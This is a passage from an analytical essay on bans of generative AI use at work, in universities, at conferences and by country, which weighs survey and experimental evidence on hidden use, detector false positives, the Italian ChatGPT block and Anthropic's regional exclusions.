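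Two thirds of these workers had used forbidden AI, while only 6 percent of the Danes worked under a ban. The surveys cover different countries and were more than a year apart, and PagerDuty's respondents all worked for large companies, which tend to have more rules. But the main reason for the difference is probably that "not permitted" covers far more than a total ban. A company that has approved only one chatbot forbids most AI tools, so its staff can break the rule several times a day even though they are allowed to use AI. Most forbidden AI use at work is probably the use of unapproved tools at companies that allow others.

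The PagerDuty figures are also a reason not to judge a rule by how often people break it. In organisations with at least 1,500 employees, 72 percent of workers had used AI in ways they believed broke the rules, a higher share than in the whole sample. But 27 percent of workers in the larger companies had put customer data into a public AI tool, compared with 40 percent in the smaller ones. Staff in large companies may break more rules because they have more rules to break, while taking more care with sensitive information.

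Companies did enforce some of these rules. Of those who had used AI outside company policy, 48 percent said they had faced formal consequences, such as a warning or disciplinary action, and 53 percent said they had received informal feedback. If that is right, the chance of being caught at some point during a career at such a company is well above zero. Presumably most of those people were using company computers, where visits to a chatbot are easy to log. It is unclear from the survey whether they stopped afterwards or switched to using AI on their phones.

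Many of them also think the rules are unfair. In the same survey, 81 percent believed their company applied its AI rules differently to leaders than to everyone else, and 78 percent of senior leaders agreed. If Tyler is right that legitimacy depends on fair procedures, a company undermines the legitimacy of its rules when it disciplines a clerk for dictating emails to a chatbot but lets a director do the same. Legitimacy is the only thing that could lead employees to follow those rules on their private phones.

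### Whether bans cause the hiding

In the Melbourne survey, 61 percent of employees had avoided revealing their AI use and 44 percent had broken a policy, so at least 17 percent had hidden their use without, by their own account, breaking a policy. A 2024 survey by Microsoft and LinkedIn, which Canale and Soulis cite, found that 52 percent of those who used AI at work were reluctant to admit using it for their most important tasks. Both companies want people to use AI at work, so they had little reason to exaggerate that reluctance.

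People hide AI use even when it is permitted because others may think less of them. Xia, Constantinides and colleagues (2026), in *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It*, cite research in which disclosing AI use lowered trust in people and made them and their work seem less credible. They also report that some words chatbots overuse, such as "delve", became noticeably less common once the overuse was widely known, as people tried to distance their writing from AI.

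Xia and colleagues interviewed 19 people in fields such as law, data science, human resources and research, all of whom used generative AI for work at least once a week. They excluded anyone whose organisation explicitly prohibited it, because they were studying how people learn to use AI and a ban might have limited what participants could learn from. Any hiding they found therefore could not have been a response to a total ban.

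Researchers found a good deal of hidden AI use among workers. Earlier researchers had attributed such hiding to shame or a wish for status, but some of these workers took pride in it. To remove every sign of AI from a document, they had to know what a good document in their field looked like, so they saw a result that nobody could recognise as AI's work as proof of their own expertise.

Participants said they learned a lot about AI from colleagues who shared what they knew. People who hide all traces of the chatbot keep their colleagues from learning how to use it well, so the loss of shared learning that critics attribute to bans also happens without them. Nineteen interviews can't show how common this is, and people who use AI every week may be better at hiding it than most.

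Other evidence suggests that prohibitions do increase hiding. In the 2023 experiment with paid writers, a direct request not to use AI, by itself, reduced admitted use far more than actual use. This is the only randomised evidence on the point, and it comes from strangers doing a short online task. An employee with a career to protect might have more reason to lie, or might find it harder to lie to a manager in person.

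In a PagerDuty survey, 39 percent of respondents said they would rather stay quiet about their use of AI than disclose it and risk hearing that it was not allowed. This suggests that people hide AI use when they merely expect a prohibition, so an employer that has no policy may also not know about it. Asked for reasons to hide AI use, 33 percent of those who used it for work mentioned scrutiny from managers, 29 percent were unsure whether they had permission, and another 30 percent mentioned restrictive policies or fear of their colleagues' judgement. Janke reports policies and fear of judgement as a single figure, although an employer could remove the first by changing a rule and could do little about the second.

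A rough calculation shows how a ban might change the number of employees who hide their chatbot use. If a workplace allows chatbots and 60 of its 100 employees use one, as in the Danish survey, and 42 percent of those users at least sometimes avoid revealing it, as in the Melbourne survey, then about 25 people hide their use and 35 are open about it. If the employer then bans chatbots and use falls to 20 people, all of whom hide it, there are slightly fewer hidden users than before but no open ones.

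This calculation mixes two surveys and assumes the ban caused the whole Danish difference, which it probably did not. If the ban stopped only a third of users instead of two thirds, there would be 40 hidden users, up from the original 25. Whether a ban increases hidden use therefore depends on how many people obey it, which is what employers are least able to measure. In either case, the employer loses the 35 open users who could have shown it how its staff use AI and what goes wrong.

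An employee who keeps quiet about using a permitted chatbot deceives colleagues, but may still be using an account that the employer pays for and can inspect. If chatbots are banned and the employee uses one on a private phone, the employer has no account to inspect.

Some AI use would stay hidden even if employers lifted their bans. At several of the Australian organisations, staff had used ChatGPT before there was any policy, and some continued after their employer supplied an approved tool, usually because they thought the approved one was worse or harder to access. One manager attributed this to "inertia". The users included administrators with special access to the organisation's systems, and one interviewee admitted preparing a technical report with an unapproved tool.

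### What the breach-cost figure can show

People who warn about hidden AI use often quote a figure from IBM's 2025 study of data breaches, which covered only organisations that had had a breach. According to Canale and Soulis, the average breach cost $670,000 more where shadow AI was widespread, and a fifth of the organisations in the study had suffered a breach that involved it.

For that reason, the figure can't show whether hidden AI use makes a breach more likely. It also doesn't show that hidden use caused the extra cost. A company that doesn't know which AI tools its staff use may also be slow to update its software and notice an intruder, and either would make a breach more expensive. The figure is also very weak evidence about bans, since only 37 percent of the organisations had policies to manage AI or detect shadow AI.

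Suppose the figure did measure the cost of hidden use, and that a ban could eliminate that cost. A company with 1,000 employees, 600 of whom use chatbots and save 3 percent of their hours, gains the equivalent of 18 full-time staff. If a ban reduced the number of users to 200, the company would lose the equivalent of 12. At 80,000 dollars each, this comes to 960,000 dollars a year. The ban would pay for itself only if the company suffered roughly three breaches every two years.

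These numbers are a generous estimate of AI's benefits, because employees estimated their own time savings and Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on earnings or recorded hours. Even if the savings were half as large, the company would need a breach about every 17 months for a ban to break even. So the breach-cost figure by itself is a poor argument for or against a total ban at an ordinary company, although critics use it against bans when they say that bans create shadow AI and shadow AI costs 670,000 dollars.

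Canale and Soulis also cite a mathematical model of how organisations can govern AI that staff bring to work. In that model, prohibition leaves nearly as much risk as the baseline approach. This result presumably depends on how many people the model assumes will evade a ban, and the Danish comparison suggests that fewer may do so than critics suppose.

### Why an employer might ban AI anyway

The average cost of a data breach is a poor guide to a law firm's risk. A solicitor who gives a client's file to an outside company without permission may have broken a professional duty even if nobody ever misuses the file, and the firm can lose the client over one such case. A single upload can therefore do serious harm, which is probably why bans have lasted longest in law and financial advice.

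A ban in these firms can be worthwhile even if some staff ignore it. If it cuts the share of staff who paste documents into public chatbots from 60% to 20%, it removes up to two thirds of the risk. It removes less if the staff who ignore it are also the ones who are careless with documents, which seems likely. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues' interviewees mostly described staff who had leaked information because they did not know what counted as sensitive, and one said "people were not trying to be malicious". A ban would work on such people if they heard about it, but so would a short explanation of what they must not upload.

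A ban can also give an employer time to find a secure tool. When ChatGPT appeared, few employers had one to offer, so allowing AI would have meant allowing public tools. Large organisations need a long time to choose and pay for something better. One of the Australian operators plans in five-year cycles, and another feared that it would miss an opportunity because its regulator approves spending every four years. At a third, the obstacle was that an approved tool would cost money, while staff could use the public one for free.

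Some of these organisations blocked public chatbots soon after ChatGPT's release. Others tolerated them until they had supplied an approved tool and only then imposed a block, because they thought staff with no alternative would find one for themselves. An early block protects data while staff wait for the approved tool, if they obey it, while a later block keeps their use visible in the meantime. Temporary bans also tend to last. If staff have to wait four years for an approved tool, those who are going to break the ban will have formed the habit long before the tool arrives.

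A ban gives the employer a clear ground for discipline after a leak. A rule against uploading client data would too, but it is harder to enforce because the firm has to find out what the employee typed, which it usually can't do if the account is private. Under a total ban, the firm only has to show that the employee used a chatbot. It can also tell the client and the regulator that it had forbidden the conduct. How much that helps depends on what else the firm did. If managers knew that half the office was using ChatGPT and did nothing until something leaked, the ban looks more like a way to shift the blame than a precaution.

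Cautious employees may welcome a ban because it gives them a reason to say no. If a partner asks a trainee to run a contract through a chatbot, the trainee can point to the rule instead of objecting on personal grounds, which is awkward for someone who wants a job at the end of the year. At ICML, most of the reviewers who explained why they had not used AI cited the policy. Half of the employees in the Melbourne survey felt that they would be left behind if they did not use AI at work. A ban could relieve that pressure if they believed their colleagues were obeying it too, but employees who obey it fall further behind if their colleagues don't.

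The strongest practical argument for a total ban is its simplicity, but bans have become less simple as software companies add AI to ordinary products. Several of the Australian interviewees complained that suppliers switched on AI features in programs the organisation had already approved, sometimes mentioning it only in small print. An employee who accepts a suggested reply in an email program may have used generative AI without noticing. An employer that wants a total ban therefore has to make exceptions, as ICML did for web search and spell checkers, and explain where they end.

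People give up much less under a narrow ban. The Chinese chatbot DeepSeek was the only AI system that all 27 of the Australian organisations blocked, which they did on government advice. Employees lose almost nothing by obeying that rule, because other chatbots do the same work, so even a weak sense of duty should be enough to make them comply. An employer that bans every chatbot asks its staff to give up the whole benefit, and the harder their use is to detect, the more it has to rely on their obedience.

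## Who obeys, who is accused and who gains

Suppose two trainees at a firm that bans chatbots are competing for one permanent job, and a chatbot would save each of them three hours a week. Neither gains an advantage if both obey the ban or both break it, but if only one breaks it, the partners will see that trainee getting more done without knowing why. When enforcement is weak, the job may go to the trainee who is more willing to break the rule.

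### Students under an imaginary ban

Carvajal, Franco and Isaksson (2024), in *Will Artificial Intelligence Get in the Way of Achieving Gender Equality?*, found signs that a ban could favour men in this way. They surveyed 595 students anonymously during lectures at the Norwegian School of Economics between November 2023 and April 2024. Each student read one of two randomly assigned descriptions of an imaginary eight-week course on environmental policy. The professor explicitly allowed ChatGPT during coursework in one version and explicitly forbade it in the other. Neither version mentioned checks or penalties, so the ban was close to an unenforced one.

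| Said they were likely or very likely to use ChatGPT | Allowed | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 87.3% | 66.7% |
| Women | 82.8% | 45.6% |

The gap between men's and women's use of ChatGPT was small enough to be chance when the professor allowed it, but 21 percentage points when the professor banned it. In a class with equal numbers of men and women, men would make up 51 percent of users if ChatGPT were allowed and 59 percent if it were banned.

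In the study by Carvajal and colleagues, the ban put off about a quarter of the men who would otherwise have used ChatGPT and nearly half of the women. The researchers therefore overstate their result when they write that men intend to use AI regardless of the policy. Women with the highest admission grades reacted most strongly. But only 145 women reported a grade, which leaves about 15 in each fifth of the grade range for each version of the course, and the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance.

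Students' attitudes to risk, their views on AI and their experience with it explained little of the gap. The researchers suggest that women may be more inclined to follow rules or to trust the professor, but they did not measure either. Fear of being caught may also play a part, since 52 percent of men and 44 percent of women disagreed that professors can easily tell when a student has used ChatGPT.

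These are stated intentions about a hypothetical course. If women are more reluctant than men to admit that they would break a rule, the gap in actual behavior is smaller than the gap in stated intentions. Carvajal and colleagues doubt this, because the reluctance would have to vary with grades as well as gender. Such variation is plausible, since top students may care more about looking honest, even in an anonymous survey.

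Students who obey a ban may miss out on a skill that employers value. Carvajal and colleagues also asked 1,143 Norwegian managers to score invented job candidates. Listing expertise in generative AI instead of Microsoft Office raised the scores of women with top grades by 7.6 percent, with no similar gain for men. So the women who seemed most likely to obey a ban also had the most to gain from the skill. But a student can obey a ban in one course and still learn to use AI elsewhere. In an earlier version of the paper, Carvajal and colleagues took no position on whom a ban would harm, because nobody yet knew whether ChatGPT helps or hinders critical thinking. If ChatGPT hinders it, the men who ignore the ban lose out instead.

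### When a ban removes an accessibility aid

People who have no good substitute for AI lose more by obeying a ban. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (Cha, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 39 software professionals who are blind or have low vision. Many blind programmers use a screen reader, which reads the contents of the screen aloud. One participant said that finding an error in 1,000 lines of code could mean going through them character by character for a whole day, whereas ChatGPT could point to missing parentheses on line 998. Others used AI to describe the diagrams and screenshots that colleagues sent them, instead of repeatedly asking a sighted colleague for help.

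Eight of the 39 participants had employers who banned generative AI altogether, and five of those eight admitted using it secretly. Three participants used it on their own laptops rather than company machines. One person who sometimes supervises other employees had "turned a blind eye" to such use a few times.

The interviews show why the benefit of a breach, $b$ in the deterrence condition, can be unusually large for blind professionals. A blind programmer who obeys a ban may lose the only way to do a task without help, while a sighted programmer loses some time, so a blind programmer needs a much stronger sense of duty to obey. Five out of eight is not an estimate of how often blind professionals break bans, because the sample is tiny and the other three may have broken bans without saying so.

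Secret use is also riskier for visually impaired workers. They find it harder to notice when a chatbot has invented something, and they often have to ask a sighted colleague to check, which is awkward when they are breaking a ban. Cha and colleagues urge employers to treat AI as an accommodation for disabled staff. Such an exemption would remove the conflict for those who ask. However, asking means disclosing the disability, and some participants valued AI partly because it let them avoid that. One said he had lost projects many times after clients learned he was visually impaired.

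### How an honest person gets accused

Rule-makers who want to catch more breaches often use AI-text detectors, which sometimes flag people who have kept the rule. A detector's false positive rate is the share of rule-abiding cases that it marks as breaches. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) measured this rate in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* by testing five detectors on 50,156 peer reviews. They started with 3,499 reviews that people wrote for conferences between 2013 and 2017, before ChatGPT. They then had language models write new reviews of the same papers, expand a human reviewer's main points, or polish a finished human review.

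Many conferences let reviewers polish their text with AI but not generate it, so a reviewer whose polished text is flagged as AI-generated is falsely accused. In the harder part of the test, the commercial detectors Pangram and GPTZero flagged 3.1 and 3.4 percent of the polished reviews. Pangram flagged none of the reviews written without AI, and GPTZero flagged 1 percent of them. The best of the three free detectors missed about 30 percent of the fully AI-generated reviews and still flagged 4.6 percent of the polished ones.

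A reviewer's risk of being flagged depends on factors unrelated to honesty. Pangram flagged 0.5 percent of the reviews polished by one model and 5.5 percent of those polished by another. It also flagged at least 1 percent of human-written reviews that had been machine-translated into another language and back, which suggests a risk for people who draft in their own language and then translate. Trying to avoid suspicion can increase the risk. When Saha and colleagues put polished reviews through software that disguises AI text, GPTZero's false positive rate rose from 3 to 66 percent.

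Even a low error rate can produce many false positives at a large conference. Reviewers for NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, wrote more than 75,000 reviews in 2025. At a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, a detector would wrongly flag 75 of 75,000 innocent reviews, and at 3 percent it would flag 2,250. The larger figure assumes that every reviewer obeyed the rule and used AI only to polish their review. If a third had done so and the rest had written unaided, the detector Pangram would wrongly flag about 750.

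The number of wrongful accusations is only half of the problem, because someone who has to judge a flagged review needs to know how likely it is that the reviewer is innocent. This depends on how common breaches are. Let $r$ be the share of reviews that break the rule, $t$ the share of those breaches that the detector flags, and $f$ its false positive rate. By Bayes' rule, the share of flagged reviews that are innocent is

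$$\frac{f(1-r)}{f(1-r) + t\,r}.$$

The top line counts the innocent reviews that the detector flags, and the bottom line counts everything it flags. Pangram caught 97 percent of the reviews that models wrote from simple instructions, so take $t$ as 97 percent and $f$ as 3.1 percent. For 75,000 reviews, if everyone who obeys the rule has polished with AI, the results are:

| Share of reviews that break the rule | Guilty reviews flagged | Innocent reviews flagged | Innocent share of all flagged reviews |
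|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 730 | 2,300 | 76% |
| 5% | 3,640 | 2,210 | 38% |
| 20% | 14,550 | 1,860 | 11% |
| 50% | 36,380 | 1,160 | 3% |

Every row uses the same detector, but if almost everyone obeys the rule, most of the people accused are innocent. A positive result is therefore weaker evidence when more people obey. The 20 percent row may be the most realistic for an AI conference. The company behind Pangram estimated that AI wrote 21 percent of the reviews for another machine learning conference, ICLR 2026, although Saha and colleagues think this figure probably includes reviews that people wrote with some AI help.

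The table also assumes the worst case, in which every obedient reviewer polishes with AI. If only one in five does and Pangram never flags the rest, the effective false positive rate is about 0.6 percent, and the innocent share in the 5 percent row falls from 38 to 11 percent.

False accusations also weaken deterrence. Someone who obeys still faces an expected penalty of $f \times F$, so what counts is how much a breach adds to it. Leaving aside disapproval and duty, a person breaks the rule when

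$$b > (p - f) \times F.$$

If a reviewer can disguise AI text well enough to lower $p$ to 3 percent, and honest polishers face the same 3 percent, then obeying gives no protection, whatever the penalty.

A total ban largely avoids this problem. Polishing then breaks the rule too, so a reviewer flagged for it is not falsely accused, and Pangram flagged none of the unaided reviews. But the ban also forbids a use that many people think harmless, and most reviewers who kept polishing would go undetected, since Pangram marked about three quarters of the polished reviews as human.

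### The rejected papers at NeurIPS

In June 2026, NeurIPS announced that it was rejecting 178 position papers, which argue for a point of view, for excessive use of AI in the writing. These were 18.4 percent of those submitted. *AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track* (NeurIPS, 2026) explains that authors could use AI in their research, but could use it in the paper itself only for copy-editing or similarly minor changes. The organisers used Pangram to divide each paper into passages of about 100 words, then looked at the share of passages it flagged.

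| Share of passages flagged | Further grounds | Papers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | None | 77 | Rejected |
| At least 80% | An author's other submissions also raised suspicion | 79 | Rejected |
| At least 50% | The author had denied using AI or had declared nothing | 22 | Rejected |
| 80% to 90% | None | 123 | Rejected unless the authors could show that they had kept to the policy |

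The error rate of 3 percent can't be applied directly to these papers, because the reviews that Saha and colleagues tested had only about 350 words, which Pangram mostly treats as a single passage. The organisers rejected a paper only if Pangram flagged at least half of its many passages. Suppose a polished paper has 20 passages and Pangram wrongly flags each with a probability of 3 percent. If the errors were independent, the chance of ten or more flags would be less than one in a billion.

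Pangram's errors on passages from the same paper may not be independent, because an author's style runs through the whole paper. If Pangram mistakes one polished passage for AI text, it may well do the same with the next. In the extreme case where it flags either every passage of a paper or none, 3 percent of honestly polished papers would fail. Saha and colleagues therefore warn against applying their figure to whole papers in either direction.

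In NeurIPS's own checks of Pangram, none of 159 papers from a 2022 conference, held before ChatGPT, had half or more of its passages flagged. The organisers also took ten passages from such papers and had AI edit each in six ways that the policy allowed or arguably allowed, and Pangram flagged none of the results. These checks are reassuring about authors who use no AI, but they are weaker evidence about those who use it to polish their writing, since zero flags in 60 edited passages is still compatible with an error rate of 3 percent per passage.

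For each of the 123 papers with a chance of appeal, the authors had to supply a version history showing the paper before and after AI edited it, with an analysis showing that the AI had added no new substance. The organisers argued that the research community should not bear the burden of telling responsible AI users from irresponsible ones. That burden therefore falls on the authors, including those who obeyed. Someone who wrote a paper alone, polished it with a chatbot and saved over the old draft has little evidence to offer.

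### How detection can increase AI use

*LLM Detection as an Intervention* (Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg, 2026) proves that under some conditions, more detection leads some writers to use AI more, however severe the penalty. More detection may therefore not help the people who obey the rule.

In their model, a writer decides how much of a task to give to a language model and how much to edit the result. Several features of the text affect its quality. The detector measures only one, such as how often certain AI-sounding words appear, and flags any text that exceeds a fixed limit. AI text has more of this feature than the writer's own text, but the writer's own text may exceed the limit too. The writer knows the limit and can edit the text to get below it, but this takes effort that would not be worthwhile without a detector. The writer chooses whatever gives the best quality after subtracting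 the effort of writing and editing and any penalty.

In a hypothetical example, a writer's own arguments are worth 10 points and the writer's verbal tics subtract 1. A chatbot's arguments are worth 11.5 points, but its tics subtract 3. Editing out the tics takes effort equivalent to 2 points for the writer's own text and 3.2 for the chatbot's. For simplicity, the example ignores the effort of writing.

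| | No detector, so no editing | Detector with a severe penalty, so the writer edits |
|---|---|---|
| Writes unaided | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 − 2 = 8 |
| Uses the chatbot | 11.5 − 3 = 8.5 | 11.5 − 3.2 = 8.3 |

Without a detector, the writer works alone because the chatbot's tics spoil its better arguments. With a detector, the writer has to edit whether or not they use the chatbot, and editing removes the chatbot's main drawback, so using it becomes the better choice. A larger penalty makes no difference, because the edited text never incurs it. In this example, a writer who stays honest also loses a full point because of the detector, while someone who was using the chatbot anyway loses only 0.2.

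I chose these numbers to produce the effect, and the theorem is similarly limited.

The effect depends on such numbers. If editing the chatbot's text took 4 points of effort instead of 3.2, the writer would keep writing without it. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that some writers will use AI more under certain conditions, but not that average use rises. They also prove that detection never increases AI use if writers cannot evade the detector by editing, or if the detector penalises a feature that improves the text, such as polish. Their only data are on how often certain words appear in paper abstracts, which does not show how much the authors used AI.

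The model also leaves out duty. With the detector in use, using the chatbot scores only 0.3 points higher than working alone, so a writer whose sense of duty is worth more than that will still work alone and take on the extra work of editing.

### Punishing the careless

Detection also affects which rule-breakers are punished. Saha and colleagues expect that under a total ban, detectors would mainly catch careless people and push determined ones to hide their use better. The check that led ICML to reject 497 papers had the same bias. Suppose 50 reviewers paste a chatbot's answer straight into the form and another 50 spend ten minutes reworking it. A check that catches 40 of the first group and one of the second mostly punishes carelessness, since both groups used AI.

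This can damage a rule-maker's legitimacy even if every accusation is correct, because people who care about fair procedures may resent one that cunning people can escape. The damage is worse if the rule-maker can choose whom to punish. An employer whose logs show that half the office uses ChatGPT could discipline only the person it already wanted to dismiss.

One defence of a check that catches only careless people is that those who broke a rule can't complain just because others got away with it. Another is that careless people may do the most harm. A reviewer who pastes a chatbot's answer without reading it probably does more damage than one who reworks it, so the check could still remove the worst reviews. This second defence is weaker for confidentiality rules, because a client's file leaves the firm however carefully the solicitor edits the chatbot's answer.

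Occasional punishment may also reassure people who never wanted to break the rule. Shinada and Yamagishi (2007), in *Punishing free riders*, argue that punishment promotes cooperation directly, by giving freeriders, who benefit from other people's cooperation without contributing, a reason to cooperate. It can also do so indirectly, by leading people who cooperate only if others do to expect that others will. In the earlier example of ten teams, the whole firm ended up using chatbots because Team 2 would obey only if all nine other teams did. If the firm had disciplined Team 1 at once and Team 1 had started obeying again, neither Team 2 nor the rest would have had a reason to stop.

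This works only if the others hear about the punishment, and the news, like Hill Dickinson's email to its staff, may also reveal how common breaches are. Someone who learns that NeurIPS rejected 178 papers may conclude that the organisers are serious, or that everyone else is using AI. The others also have to believe that the accused were guilty. If people who kept the rule see an innocent colleague punished, they learn that obeying won't protect them.

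## National blocks and regional exclusions

Some bans on AI use apply to a whole country, and either its government or the company that provides the service can impose them. In spring 2023, the Italian authorities made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy for about four weeks. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, refuses customers in countries it does not list as supported, including China, Russia and Iran. The Chinese government also restricts ChatGPT.

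People in an excluded country usually encounter the ban as a blocked website, so it works partly as a technical barrier. Studies of these bans therefore mainly measure how hard the barrier is to get past, and provide less evidence about whether people respect the rule itself.

### Italy's block on ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an emergency order suspending OpenAI's processing of personal data. It objected that OpenAI told people too little about the data it used for training and did not check users' ages. OpenAI responded by blocking access from Italy, according to Pollicino and De Gregorio's *The lessons learned from Italy's ban of ChatGPT*.

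The order bound OpenAI, not its users, so an Italian who got round the block was not disobeying the Garante. It was easy to enforce against OpenAI because the Garante had only one company to watch, and that company complied at once, offered to cooperate on safeguards and restored its service in Italy by the end of April. Pollicino and De Gregorio think that talking to OpenAI first could have avoided the block, and criticise the order for not mentioning how the Garante weighed users' freedom to access ChatGPT.

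The best-known claim about the block is that it halved the output of Italian programmers. It comes from *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, in which Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) studied more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. GitHub records the time of every action, so they could compare the change in activity in Italy with the change in Austria and France over the same days.

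They measured output by whether a user published a finished version of a program, which GitHub calls a release. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, about 2.4 percent made a release on an average day. In the first two business days after the block, the Italians' chance of making one fell by 1.2 percentage points relative to the others', which is where the 50 percent figure comes from. Given the margin of error, the true drop could have been anywhere from about 10 to 90 percent. It disappeared over the next three business days. There was no clear change in broader measures of activity or among users who listed no organisation.

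Kreitmeir and Raschky also found a rise in Google searches for tools that get round blocks. They suspected that output had dropped because programmers lost time looking for a way back to ChatGPT. But the searches do not show how many people succeeded.

A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced this paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which changed almost every part of the design.

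| | First version, April 2023 | Later version, June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub users | Over 8,000 | Over 36,000 |
| Compared with | Austria and France | Austria, France and Spain |
| Business days in the main comparison | Two before and two after | Four before and four after |
| Main measure of output | Releases | Any of several kinds of productive action |
| Main division of users | With or without a listed organisation | Accounts opened before 2017, or since |
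| Main result | Releases down by about half, in one group | No clear overall change in output |

In the later version, the less experienced users (those with newer accounts) did more without ChatGPT. Their chance of recording any output on a given day was about 10 percent higher in the first two business days, after which the effect shrank. Project owners also accepted a larger share of the changes these users suggested. The more experienced users closed somewhat fewer issues (bug reports and other tasks), but this result is weak and could be due to chance.

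One explanation is that ChatGPT was slowing beginners down. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a study in which 52 percent of its answers to programming questions were wrong and people overlooked the errors 39 percent of the time. They add that ChatGPT may simply have been a distraction.

The 50 percent figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of how much the block reduced output. The later version's main results do not report releases separately, so they do not directly refute the figure, but the broader measures would probably have shown some sign of it if output had really halved. The remaining evidence shows that the block caused no visible collapse in coding and that many people quickly looked for a way round it. Other AI tools, including the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, remained available throughout. Chatbots also wrote much worse code in 2023 than they do now, so a government cannot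 use either version to estimate the effect of a block today.

### Scientists in countries without ChatGPT

*Where there's a will there's a way* (Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, 2024) provides evidence on longer exclusions. It uses preprints, papers that scientists post online before a journal has reviewed them, to estimate how often scientists used ChatGPT in countries where they had no legal access to it.

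Nobody could observe the scientists' use of ChatGPT directly, so Bao and colleagues had it polish thousands of abstracts written before ChatGPT existed, then trained a classifier to tell the original and polished versions apart by their wording. They ran the classifier on preprints posted up to March 2024. They counted a preprint as coming from a country without access only if none of its authors had legal access.

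Estimated use was higher in countries where ChatGPT was off limits. The gap was 7.9 percentage points on bioRxiv and medRxiv, the main preprint sites for biology and medicine, and 2.2 points on arXiv, which covers subjects such as physics and computer science. In August 2023, the classifier flagged about 22 percent of preprints from China and 11 percent of those from countries with access.

This does not mean that the exclusion increased use, since Chinese scientists have more reason than British ones to want help with English and might have used ChatGPT even more if it had been legal. To test this, Bao and colleagues compared only Asian countries where English is not an official language, such as China and South Korea. Use was still 2.2 points higher in the countries without access. That makes a large reduction less likely but doesn't rule it out, because China and South Korea differ in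 more than their access to ChatGPT. Over 80 percent of the preprints from countries without access came from China, so the result mostly describes China.

The gap had already appeared when Baidu opened its Ernie Bot to the general public at the end of August 2023. Legal Chinese chatbots may have produced some of the text flagged after that date.

For a cleaner test, Bao and colleagues looked separately at the ten weeks after ChatGPT's launch, when it had no major public rival. They found no significant difference between countries with and without access, but there was little use to compare. In biology and medicine, the classifier flagged only slightly more abstracts in those weeks than it had before ChatGPT existed, when every flag was almost certainly an error.

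The classifier also detects ChatGPT use only in polished abstracts. If scientists in America used ChatGPT mainly to write code and those in China used it mainly to fix their English, the method would exaggerate the gap. And a Chinese author might have sent the abstract to an editor in another country who used ChatGPT legally. Even so, if the exclusion had worked well, use in China should have been far below use elsewhere, and there is no sign of that. Scientists may be unusually good at getting around the exclusion, and publishing in English gives them a strong reason to try.

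### Anthropic's exclusion of Chinese-owned companies

Anthropic has never offered its Claude models commercially in China. Chinese companies used them anyway through subsidiaries in other countries, so in September 2025 Anthropic extended the ban to any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from an unsupported region, wherever it operates. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) justifies the change on the grounds that Chinese law can compel such companies to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services. It also cites the risk that they would use Claude to improve their own models.

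Distillation means training a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers routinely do this with their own models, but Anthropic forbids competitors to do it with Claude. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributes over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek.

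Later accusations were larger. In June 2026, Anthropic told a US Senate committee that operators linked to Alibaba had used about 25,000 fake accounts for 28.8 million exchanges in just over six weeks, according to ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026). By September, it had accused seven Chinese developers and attributed 151 million exchanges to a single Alibaba campaign, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026).

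These figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and campaigns for tighter export controls. The first three had not responded when TechInformed covered the accusation. According to Just Security, OpenAI has separately told Congress that DeepSeek employees got past its access restrictions, which makes the general accusation more credible. The rise from 16 million to 151 million is harder to interpret, because better detection would increase the number of reported breaches even if the actual number stayed the same.

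Account closure is a weak penalty. In the June case, each fake account delivered about 1,150 exchanges on average. If replacing a closed account cost 20 dollars (a made-up figure), closing every account would have added less than two cents to the cost of each exchange. At that price, even certain detection would hardly deter anyone. Anthropic says that when it bans one account in these networks, a new one takes its place.

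### The ordinary user

Most people who get round the exclusion are not training a rival model. *Claude封号简史* (袁, 2026), a history of Claude account closures written for Chinese readers, describes programmers who want Claude for their daily work and cannot buy it officially. Anthropic has required identity documents from some users since April 2026, yet enforcement still looks haphazard from the outside. One man in mainland China lost an account he had used for over a year because the system classified him as under 18. Others have kept theirs for years without trying to hide where they live.

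In the first half of 2026, Anthropic closed 11.4 million accounts worldwide for breaches of every kind. Users filed 398,000 appeals and won 42,000, or about one in ten. Successful appeals were less than 0.4 percent of closures, but this is not the false positive rate, because many people whose accounts Anthropic closed by mistake may never have appealed.

Someone in Shanghai has little apparent reason to feel a duty to obey this rule. It excludes people by location, and the closures seem random to them, so it has little of the procedural fairness that Tyler emphasises. According to 袁, the closures have become a running joke on the Chinese internet.

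A company that sells a service also has an incentive problem that an employer doesn't, because it earns money from breaches until it finds them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in its filing to go public, estimated that customers whose use broke its rules supplied 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. On 袁's figures, that is roughly 1.7 to 2.3 billion dollars. The estimate covers breaches of any rule, so it doesn't show how much came from excluded regions. Anthropic expanded its detection in August and September and expects the share to fall.

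### What the exclusions still achieve

People who get round an exclusion may still end up with a worse service. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined unofficial resellers, which charge customers and claim to pass their requests to models such as GPT-5. It found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 academic papers, most by authors in places with restricted access, such as China.

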